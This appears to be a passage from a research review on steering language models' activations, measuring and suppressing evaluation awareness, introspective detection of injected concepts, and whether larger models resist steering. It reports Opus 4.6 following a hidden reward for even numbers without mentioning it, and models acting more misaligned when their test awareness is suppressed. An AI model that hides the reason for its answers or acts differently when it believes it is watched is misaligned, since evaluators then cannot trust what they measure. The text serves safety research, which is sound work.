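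The researchers checked the measure by steering towards and away from evaluation awareness at a strength of 0.1, and it rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Part of this effect is automatic because they steered at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads. The descriptions could therefore change even if the model's later processing did not. They avoided this problem in a second check by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. This lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all of them, although some differences were within the noise.

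#### Steering with an edited description

The same tool can produce a steering vector. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activation at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions into activations, and added the difference at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit concerned the reward and not the answer, the result suggests that the model's choice depended on its internal representation of the reward. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

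### Models that report an inserted concept

A model that can detect an intervention on its activations might treat it as another sign of a test. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, studied whether models can detect such interventions. The experimenter adds a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the activations and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. *Introspection or entropy?* notes that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the concept in about 20% of trials. That figure is for the best layer and strength, so the rate for an arbitrary intervention would usually be lower.

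Naming the concept is weak evidence on its own, because a vector for "oceans" makes the word more likely in any text. The "yes" matters more, but it needs two controls. The first is to ask the question with nothing inserted, in case the model always says yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found no false alarms across varied prompts and moderate detection rates. Detection was strongest when the model was acting in its trained assistant role, which suggests the ability comes largely from training after the initial stage of learning to predict text.

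The second control tests whether inserting a vector only makes the model's output less certain, as the title of *Introspection or entropy?* suggests it might. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 1% and "no" 99%, a gap of 4.6 logits. If the insertion halves every gap between logits, "yes" rises to 9% even if the model detects nothing. A test with nothing inserted cannot reveal this effect, so the control should insert the same vector and ask unrelated questions whose answer is clearly "no".

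When a concept is inserted into their activations, large open models can report that something is unusual, but they don't reliably name the concept. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Training can make models better at detecting steering. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to report when a concept had been inserted into its activations. It correctly named "volcano", a concept that had not been inserted during training. Ordinary models may therefore be poor at detecting steering mainly because nobody has trained them to.

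### Whether larger models resist steering

A model steered towards an unrelated object can also drift off topic and then return to the question while the steering continues. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 post, notes that this recovery already occurs in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. People who used "Golden Gate Claude", an Anthropic model with a strongly amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, saw it try to change the subject from the bridge and sometimes briefly succeed.

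The post argues that if more capable models recover better from interventions, there may be no intervention strength that changes their behaviour without making their text incoherent. This would undermine safety tests that rely on suppressing evaluation awareness.

The post tested this by asking Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence, and the damage was measured with five short coding questions. Smaller models could be steered into answering "owl", but the largest became incoherent first. Two further questions, on geography and planets, were tested only on the three smallest models, and the larger of these also had a narrower usable range.

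The evidence is thin because the experiment used only three facts and the simplest kind of vector. Larger models may store a fact in more places, and later layers may undo the change, so a model could resist the push without detecting it. A well-known fact may also be harder to override than an uncertain judgement about whether a situation is a test. In a comment on the post, a researcher reported that a trained method based on directions in the weights showed no clear decline in effectiveness between Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 12 billion parameters.

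Other results are evidence against a general decline. In the summarisation experiments described earlier, larger models tolerated stronger steering, and a simple difference of means had a large effect on requests for clarification in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Vectors computed from a few pairs of prompts still reduced verbalised awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Training may affect a model's sensitivity to suppression as much as size does. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive than the final one. Almost every vector eliminated the earlier version's verbalised awareness, and its misaligned actions increased more.
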